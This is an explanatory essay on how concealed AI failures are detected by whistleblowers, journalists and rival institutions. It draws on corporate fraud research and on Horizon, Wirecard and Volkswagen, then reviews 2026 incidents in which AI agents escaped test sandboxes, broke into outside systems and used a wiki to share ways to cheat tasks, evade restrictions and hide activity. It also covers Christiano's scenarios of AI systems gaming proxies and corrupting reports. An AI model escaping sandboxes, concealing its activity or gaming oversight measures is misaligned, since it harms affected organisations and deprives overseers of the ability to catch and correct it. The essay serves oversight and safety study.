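# Whistleblowers, journalists and rival institutions as detectors of concealed AI failure

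## What is concealed AI failure, and why look beyond the official measures?

A concealed AI failure is a harmful malfunction or breach of rules that the people responsible for oversight do not see. These overseers may be a company's safety team, its board or a government regulator. A person, a company or an AI system may be hiding the failure, or the overseers' measures may miss it. Overseers seldom watch an AI system at work, and instead judge whether it is working safely from indicators, meaning measures, reports and test results. A failure that does not show up in the indicators can continue until somebody looks elsewhere.

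The problem is most serious at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of their products are foundation models, large general-purpose models that other organisations use to build their own tools, so one flaw can affect a bank, a hospital and a newsroom at the same time. The public learns much of what it knows about such a model from the company that sells it, and some from independent evaluators, outside organisations that test the developer's models or investigate its incidents.

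### Three ways a failure stays hidden

The simplest case is a developer that knows of a failure and does not disclose it, which requires no sophistication from the AI itself. In October 2023 a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, the self-driving unit of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had just hit, and dragged her 20 feet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, was relying on Cruise's account of the crash, although Cruise had the most to lose, and Cruise left out key details. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the company admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on the case while the company keeps to the terms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice in *Cruise Admits To Submitting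 A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the charge was providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the regulator's investigation.

An AI system can also do the misreporting itself. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gives invented examples in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In a war game, drones let the opponent take the city as long as they can corrupt the communications out of it and make everything look fine. In the same story, a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People at Cruise knew what was being concealed, but in cases like these there may be no human who knows. Someone would have to find the evidence, which for the drones would be in logs and wreckage.

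The third source involves no deception. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users too readily. OpenAI later explained that several training changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of those changes drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was off. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI trusted its automated evaluations and A/B tests over those impressions.

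Some cases do not fit neatly into one of these categories. A company may be reluctant to examine a flattering number closely, and it can be hard to tell whether an AI system is gaming a measure or whether the measure was a poor one. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano sees no clear distinction between a measure that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing it.

### Why good numbers might stop meaning much

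People caught the GPT-4o problem, which was modest. *What failure looks like* argues that a more worrying failure is possible, in which indicators stay good for years while the conditions they are meant to measure get worse.

Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime or increasing wealth on paper, from goals that are much harder to measure, such as preventing crime or gaining real control over resources. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable ones, and machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for any goal that has a score. People therefore build proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, but a proxy optimized hard enough stops tracking it. In Christiano's clearest example, law enforcement sets out to reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security. The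 figures look fine throughout, even though law enforcement eventually achieves them by hiding information about its own failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens.

Complaints bring bad news to overseers. Once overseers count complaints and reward a low number, keeping that number low becomes a goal in itself. The same could happen to any other way of reporting bad news if someone starts scoring it.

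Christiano expects that people will at first be able to fix bad proxies by improving them and adding restrictions by hand. As the whole system grows more complex, he expects this work to become too hard for human reasoning, until the fixes themselves are found by trial and error in pursuit of some other measurable objective. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. He allows for some resistance but expects it to have little effect, because populist pushes for reform are badly aimed, intellectual elites are unsure while people really are getting richer, and states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

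The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano calls attempts to suppress them "immune systems", which work only while the suppressor understands more than what it is trying to suppress. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the immune system has to run on AI too, and is then subject to the same pressure to seek influence. He adds that a society that is good at stopping small failures may never have the medium-sized one that would have alarmed it.

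*Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes overseers who work hard to catch problems. When they discover a fraudulent audit, they change the training to penalize the system heavily for any later correction. They also audit the auditors, and if someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can reveal it. This works for a while. Meanwhile, automated factories mostly make components for other automated factories, human chief executives get their talking points from AI assistants, and AI systems take over accountability, though their only real goal is to keep anyone from ever reporting a problem.

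In this world, investigators take a factory apart and find huge volumes of robots and components that they cannot understand. They follow a piece of machinery along the supply chain and still cannot tell what it is for. People also train AI systems as watchdogs to point out what is frightening. Early on, the watchdogs explain real dangers and people act on the explanations. Later, nobody can tell a real scare from a bogus one, and people grow numb to the warnings. Some AI auditors find no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human could follow. When the systems for detecting trouble finally break down, no report shows it.

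No journalist appears in either text. Competitors appear mostly as a reason not to stop, because a country that shut the machine down alone would be resigning itself to military irrelevance. Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* also bears on potential witnesses. He says that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over the work of understanding too.

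In Christiano's 2021 story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, each at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations. He would find the story significantly less scary if change were much slower, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also thinks it likely that things could become a mess much earlier, with widespread fraud and theft by AI systems. Those failures would hardly be concealed, and the difficulty would be correcting them.

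### People as a check that nobody designed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion without assuming that an AI deceives anyone. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run, which limits how far they can stray from those interests. Officials apply rules with discretion, soldiers and police can question or refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

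If AI takes over those jobs, the check disappears even if nobody decides to abolish it. Kulveit and colleagues discuss officials and soldiers rather than whistleblowers, but a person who can refuse an order can also tell someone about it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could have less and less say in the economy and the state while official indicators look excellent. The economy could thrive by traditional metrics such as GDP, and the state could have less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient services. Oversight boards might remain in place but struggle to control the AI systems that carry out policy, and any review of those systems might depend on yet more AI.

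Kulveit and colleagues doubt that other institutions will step in, even though states regulate markets and public opinion disciplines governments. Institutions can influence each other against human interests as well as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Using one institution to rescue another can also just move the problem. If the state supports everyone whom AI has put out of work, it gains leverage over them and no longer depends on their taxes. Much the same incentives to adopt AI also act on every institution at once.

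The paper gives specific reasons why two likely checks, the media and competition, could fail. Wealthy companies can fund or buy media outlets, and companies with heavy investments in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Competition would weaken oversight, because firms that keep strict human oversight would probably lose ground to firms that hand control to AI. The paper does not consider at length the opposite possibility, that a competitor might profit from exposing a rival's failure.

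As part of their remedy, Kulveit and colleagues propose more measurement, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. That seems sensible, but a new indicator can gradually become less accurate, just as an old one did, and they concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this kind of scenario leaves out society's capacity to fight back. He complains that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only reinforces the risk, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this fits poorly with the history of technology. His criticism is fair but slightly overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily".

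But Jedlička also relies on an old sociological idea, that people respond to their interpretation of a situation rather than its objective state. Depositors who believe that a bank is failing will bring it down, however sound it is. The same idea is a reason not to be too confident of a backlash, because a failure that no one has heard of provokes no opposition. Much of this dispute therefore depends on whether news of trouble gets out. Neither side has measured that, and both are reasoning from mechanisms and analogies.

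### What it takes for the news to get out

A channel is a route by which knowledge of a concealed failure reaches people who can act on it. Five things have to happen for any channel to work.

1. Someone observes the failure, or at least its traces.
2. That person recognises it as a failure. Christiano's factory inspectors have full access and still get stuck here.
3. They decide to tell someone. The prospect of retaliation, such as dismissal or a lawsuit, bears on this step.
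4. Others check the claim and believe it. OpenAI's expert testers had voiced their unease, and good test results outweighed it.
5. The information reaches someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a court or an executive who can halt a release.

The channel works only if all five steps succeed. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of failures would make it through all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With five witnesses facing those odds, the chance that at least one gets through would rise to about 86%, but only if their chances were independent, and colleagues who share a manager and a dashboard are not independent. A sound remedy for one step can still achieve nothing if another step fails. For example, legal protection for people who speak up helps at the third step, but it can't help if no one saw the failure.

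Concealed failures can come to light through three channels outside official reporting. Insiders, meaning current and former employees and contractors with first-hand knowledge of an organisation's work, can become whistleblowers by reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act. Journalists can find these insiders, check their accounts against documents and other witnesses, and publish them. Rival developers and independent evaluators have technical skills that most reporters lack, so they can test a company's claims themselves.

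Whistleblowers, journalists and rival institutions each depend on something that AI is changing. When AI systems replace staff, fewer people are in a position to observe a failure. Reporters who use AI tools to search documents and check facts may miss whatever the tools miss. And if competitors, evaluators and newsrooms all build on the same few foundation models, they may make the same mistakes about the same cases, so ten findings of no failure could be little stronger evidence than one.

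## Who exposed hidden failures before AI?

The most systematic evidence on who brings hidden failures to light comes from corporate fraud in the United States, where the exposure of a large fraud almost always sets off a shareholder lawsuit that researchers can find. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started with 2,171 such suits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only American companies with more than $750 million in assets, excluded suits that a court had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and after a few more filters had 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Almost all of these companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so strictly speaking the frauds are alleged.

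Dyck and colleagues read around 800 news articles for each case to work out who started the chain of events that exposed it. This was often not the person who became famous. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. Short sellers, investors who bet that a share price will fall, were harder to spot because they have good reasons to stay hidden, so the researchers credited a short seller whenever bets against a company had been abnormally high in the three months before the news broke.

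In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152. Its last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
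| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

These figures come from the October 2009 manuscript of Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), published in the *Journal of Finance*. Employees also rank first in an earlier working paper, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), at 19%, with industry regulators at 16%, the media and auditors at 14% each and the SEC at 6%. The working paper covered 230 cases, and the later version leaves out 14 in which the company seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity.

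The people officially responsible for oversight did badly. Auditors and the SEC, which regulates American securities markets, together exposed 26 frauds, as many as employees did. One reason may be that auditors do not see finding fraud as their job. Dyck and colleagues cite the head of a large accounting firm, who described an audit as a check on financial statements that relies on information from the company. The road-safety regulator in the Cruise case also relied on information from the company it was overseeing.

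The table probably undercounts employees. Dyck and colleagues credited the media only when an article cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off the reporter.

### Access, money and reputation

Dyck and colleagues explain the pattern by what each group can see and what it stands to gain. Employees come across evidence of fraud in their ordinary work, while a short seller has to search the accounts for it. Inside access made a potential detector about 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The effect disappears when larger frauds get more weight. Dyck and colleagues take this to mean that the effort of searching stops mattering when enough is at stake.

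Money has a larger effect, of about 23 points. Under the federal False Claims Act, a private person who exposes fraud against the US government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees there are more likely to qualify for a reward. They exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. Dyck and colleagues checked whether more frivolous suits, closer regulation or flatter hierarchies in health care explained the gap, and none did. But there were only 26 employee cases in all, and those percentages work out to about seven of 17 frauds in health care.

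Reputation is an incentive to expose fraud for journalists and for hardly anyone else. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 peers in similar jobs. A year later, none of the 17 had moved to a worse job, against 12% of the peers, and slightly more of them had moved to a better one. By contrast, half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within the year, compared with about 15% when somebody else outside management exposed it, and the 16 did not measurably gain new clients.

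The analysts and newspapers that exposed frauds tended to be prominent already. Half of the analysts appeared in an influential annual ranking, compared with a tenth of other analysts covering the same companies. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* exposed 10 of the 11 frauds that daily newspapers uncovered. Perhaps only prominent sources are believed, or perhaps only they can take the risk, since a lesser newspaper might lose advertisers.

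Employees have the best access to evidence of hidden failures but the worst incentives to report them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their responsibilities significantly altered. Many hid their identity, although Dyck and colleagues put the share at 45% in one passage and 37% in another. All of these employees decided that speaking was worth it, so those who kept quiet may have expected worse. Dyck and colleagues find it surprising that any employees talk at all.

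In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for auditors and protected employees who report fraud. Around the same time, new auditing standards gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud. The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that protecting employees had any effect. They had only about two years of data after the change, and accountants were under unusual public pressure during that period.

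### How much never comes out

The evidence above covers only frauds that were caught. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how many go undetected. About a fifth of large public companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal, they all had to find new auditors. Reporters, short sellers and the companies' own directors also had reason to scrutinize their books.

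Suppose Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal. Any extra fraud found among them would then reflect the extra scrutiny. To take invented numbers, if fraud was found at 3% of Andersen's clients and 1% of other companies, then ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of the fraud, since even the suspicious new auditors will have missed some.

Estimates of the share of misconduct that is caught range from 29% to 52%, depending on the kind of misconduct. Dyck and colleagues settle on 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. They combine this with the number of frauds exposed to estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (7% to 14%).

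The estimate's weak point is its assumption that Andersen's clients were no worse than average. Earlier accounting research supports this assumption, finding no difference in the quality of their audits. But if those clients were worse, some of the extra fraud would have nothing to do with scrutiny, and the normal rate of detection would be higher than 33%. By the paper's estimate, the table above describes how about a third of frauds came out, and nobody knows who might have exposed the rest.

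### Thirty whistleblowers

Lawsuits reveal little about how long a whistleblower waited or whom they told first. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied both in detail to help design a whistleblower programme for AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common.

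At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders, mostly mid-level employees or executives. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker give a range because public information is missing for some cases, which the lower figure counts as no retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four whistleblowers received death threats.

Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and had a known end date, it lasted a median of three years, and eight years or more in a quarter of those cases. Hesitation does not seem to explain much of this, since at least two thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it, which suggests that the internal reports often led nowhere.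 At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

Beri and Baker included only successful whistleblowers from lists of notable cases, so some of their figures are hard to generalise. For example, only 13% sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute largely to anonymous people seldom becoming famous. A brutal dismissal may also help make a case famous, which would inflate the figure for retaliation. The three-year median is hard to generalise too, because lists rarely include wrongdoing that someone stops in a week, and wrongdoing that never comes out has no end date. The share of insiders may also be too high, although Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure of 62% for its own whistleblowers, which is still a majority.

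### Horizon

Three well-documented cases show where warnings fail to get through. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office demanded the missing money from subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Some went to prison and some took their own lives.

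Subpostmasters could easily see that their cash did not match the figures on the screen, but it was harder for someone who saw only one branch to recognise a software fault. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in north Wales, suspected the software and began complaining in 2000. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. When others rang its helpline, staff told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Judges presumed that a computer was working properly unless the defence produced evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters could hardly produce that evidence without access to Fujitsu's records.

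In May 2009 the trade magazine *Computer Weekly* published the accounts of seven subpostmasters, which showed others that they were not alone. The Post Office kept insisting that Horizon was sound. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that staff could alter branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. He later testified for the more than 500 subpostmasters who sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. The ruling came nineteen years after Bates's first complaints and ten years after the magazine's article.

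The government set up an inquiry in September 2020 and made it statutory the following June, which gave its chair the power to compel witnesses (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025), but most victims still had to wait. In January 2024, ITV broadcast a drama about Bates, after which, Lloyd reports, the campaign "accelerated dramatically". By the end of September 2026, 14,000 people had received more than £1.7 billion. Some cases remain open. *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (Computer Weekly, 2026) describes about 100 prosecutions for benefits fraud that a government department brought with the Post Office's support.

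### Wirecard

Wirecard was a German payments company that reported €1.9 billion in cash that probably never existed. Unlike the subpostmasters, its early critics had the support of a national newspaper. Dan McCrum of the *Financial Times* began publishing doubts about its accounts in 2015, and in February 2016 a group of short sellers accused it of fraud and money laundering. They had all noticed real irregularities but had no proof from inside the company.

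Pav Gill, a lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, was a source for the *Financial Times*'s reporting on the company. In 2018 a colleague told him about suspicious transactions, and he started an internal investigation. Senior managers took it over, and he left under pressure later that year with a large set of documents. The newspaper published its first report based on leaked documents in January 2019.

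BaFin, the German financial regulator, responded by acting against the critics. In February 2019 it banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against McCrum and a colleague on suspicion of market manipulation. Wirecard had accused the reporters of working with short sellers. The accusation was effective because short sellers profit when a share price falls. That financial motive, which Dyck and colleagues see as a reason to look for fraud, also makes it easy to dismiss the people who find it.

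In October 2019 the newspaper published documents suggesting that Wirecard had invented customers and profits. To reassure investors, the company hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify much of the business. In June, Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, which had approved its accounts for years, refused to approve the latest ones, and the company filed for insolvency within days. The filing came five years after McCrum's first articles and 17 months after the report based on leaked documents.

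### Volkswagen

Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the controls did much less. The test results therefore looked excellent to regulators for years, and more laboratory testing of the usual kind would not have exposed the problem.

Some people inside Volkswagen knew about the software from the start. According to the statement of facts that the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, engineers objected to the software in 2006 and took the matter to a senior manager, who told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Their objection failed because the manager, who could have stopped the work, preferred to continue.

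Outsiders found Volkswagen's emissions cheating almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars with portable measuring equipment, and expected the American models to do well. Their results, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The engineers knew something was wrong but not that it was deliberate.

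California's air regulator then did its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but the regulator tested them again and found emissions were still too high. The regulator and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models unless Volkswagen gave an explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, disobeying his supervisors, told the Californian officials that the cars behaved differently in tests. The company confessed in September, and the federal agency issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September, 16 months after the university's report and about nine years after the engineers' objection.

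### Where the warnings got stuck

Warnings in these cases failed most often because people could not get others to check and believe them. Bates, McCrum and Gill all spoke up months or years before anyone in authority accepted what they said, and each faced a larger organisation with a ready explanation. By contrast, the Volkswagen engineers' manager had no reason to doubt them but did not want to act. Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, half of whom first reported internally, may have met either disbelief or unwillingness to act.

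This conclusion rests on a biased sample, because all three failures eventually came out. A failure leaves no case to study when nobody notices it or the only witness keeps quiet. Dyck and colleagues think two thirds of frauds go undetected, and many of these may have stayed hidden for one of those reasons.

Each case needed several channels because each person held only part of the proof. The subpostmasters knew what had happened in their branches, but they needed Roll to explain what Fujitsu could do without their knowledge. McCrum could publish but needed Gill's documents, and neither could make a bank confirm a balance. The West Virginia engineers could measure a car's exhaust but did not know why it was so dirty. Each case was finally settled by pressure from someone the company could not ignore: a High Court judge, an auditor whose signature it needed, or a regulator who could keep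 its cars off the market.

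## How did the AI failures of 2026 come to light?

The Horizon, Wirecard and Volkswagen scandals each took years to come out, but a series of AI failures in 2026 came out within days or months. The AI failures all involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser. Developers were training or testing the agents, often in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The agents reached real systems anyway, without the owners' permission.

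The table lists seven cases. The delay runs from the start of the incident to the day the public heard about it.

| What happened | When | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI's role |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September | 14 weeks |
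| OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki | From late May | A moderator of the site, in June | 4 September | About 14 weeks |
| OpenAI agents probed US government websites | Summer | Apparently OpenAI | About 25 September | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Irregular, the firm running the test | 18 September | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Irregular or Anthropic | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
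| A Meta model broke into outside systems | By late July | Irregular or Meta | 5 August | Unclear |

The list is incomplete. For example, Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* mentions that in May OpenAI's agents also broke into RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. It detected an intrusion in July, largely with its own AI tools, and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents.

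OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that agents were misusing its own internal systems. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

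Anyone who read only a summary of that first disclosure could have got the order of events wrong, not realizing that Hugging Face had gone public three days before OpenAI's alert. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, for example, relays OpenAI's account that its security team discovered the unusual activity, that Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on their side, and that the two teams then connected.

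OpenAI would probably have found out within days even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because OpenAI's own staff found the credentials. But OpenAI alone would then have decided when to tell anyone, and its record in the other cases suggests the public might have waited much longer.

OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, but it had known for weeks that its agents were acting outside their permitted limits. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline and restricted what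 agents could do, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack began four days later.

OpenAI disclosed all this on 26 August, the same day that two independent evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, published their review. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, described these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, quote the company's milder concession that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. Somebody at OpenAI saw part of the problem each time, but a company can fail to act on a warning even when nobody is trying to suppress it. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board, or did not understand what it meant, when they dealt with the compromised server in early July.

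### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files, although OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Services Australia learned about the breach from OpenAI.

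OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review past training and testing, a review that covered billions of runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the rest of the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address that takes cybersecurity tips from the public.

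The public learned of the breach 14 weeks after it happened. OpenAI apparently did not know for about the first eight weeks, then knew for four more before it told Australia by email, about two weeks before the public heard. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who counted 84 days from the breach to the email, said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the *Guardian*.

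The government was mostly responsible for the last two weeks of delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its security team opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and rated its impact as low. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. A member of a minister's staff, who had seen news of six other OpenAI incidents, asked whether the company would publicise this one too. The agency's head of information security replied that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Victims can also have reasons to control when news comes out. Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

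The tabled documents also correct a *Guardian* report that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. They record several discussions between the two on 19 September. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that handles cybersecurity, had contacted OpenAI on 16 September.

The number of Australian sites has grown since the announcement. Albanese at first mentioned three besides the portal. Marles called the agents' contact with those three "entirely normal" use of public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI has since notified Australia about a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The review goes back to November 2025, so it may find more sites.

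### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. From late May, OpenAI's agents used it as a message board, making more than 15,000 edits. They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. A moderator was removing pages in June, and the agents created backup pages to carry on, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", which gave the moderator a clue, though anyone can choose such a name.

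In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety non-profit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, found the edits while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* notes that they worked only from public evidence and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Besides the names, server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The logs also showed repeated visits by OpenAI employees, which were evidence that the agents were OpenAI's and a hint that the company already knew.

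Reuters published the story on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people said attempts inside OpenAI to investigate more widely had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI replied that the claim about its legal team was false, according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, which carries the Reuters report. OpenAI also disputes that the agents' activity amounted to hacking.

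The researchers could show what had happened on the wiki, but not when OpenAI found out. Reuters needed people with inside knowledge to report that, much as the *Financial Times* had needed Pav Gill's documents to take its Wirecard investigation further. Gill's documents were stronger evidence than anonymous accounts, and OpenAI disputes part of what Reuters's sources said.

### One testing firm, several developers

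Irregular is an Israeli company that tests AI models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In May it ran a hacking exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company. The fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, and the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Google says the model stopped each time it identified a target as real.

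The same security problems at Irregular had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), an Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified all the "relevant labs" in late July. By then, about two months had passed since the Gemini incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face was already in the news. Irregular was outside Google, but it was hardly an independent check, because it was reporting on a test it had set up badly.

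Several developers had the same kind of failure and were notified by the same firm at about the same time, so their responses can be roughly compared. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, and confirmed its incidents on 18 September, about seven weeks after learning of them. Much of the difference seems to come from what each company chose to publish.

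Anthropic and Meta may have found their own cases before Irregular contacted them. The cases also differed in seriousness. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that a malicious software package from one of Anthropic's models had run on 15 systems, which would have been hard to dismiss as harmless. Google also told the three companies and federal authorities about the breaches, so at some point before the article appeared, some people who could act on Google's failure knew about it while the public did not.

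### The US government websites

*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI disclosed this itself within about two days of Albanese's announcement, and paused the training of its latest models hours later.

It is unclear how long OpenAI had known. Koch (2026) writes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Koch and his co-authors are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers and wrote in response to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

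### Why the developers waited

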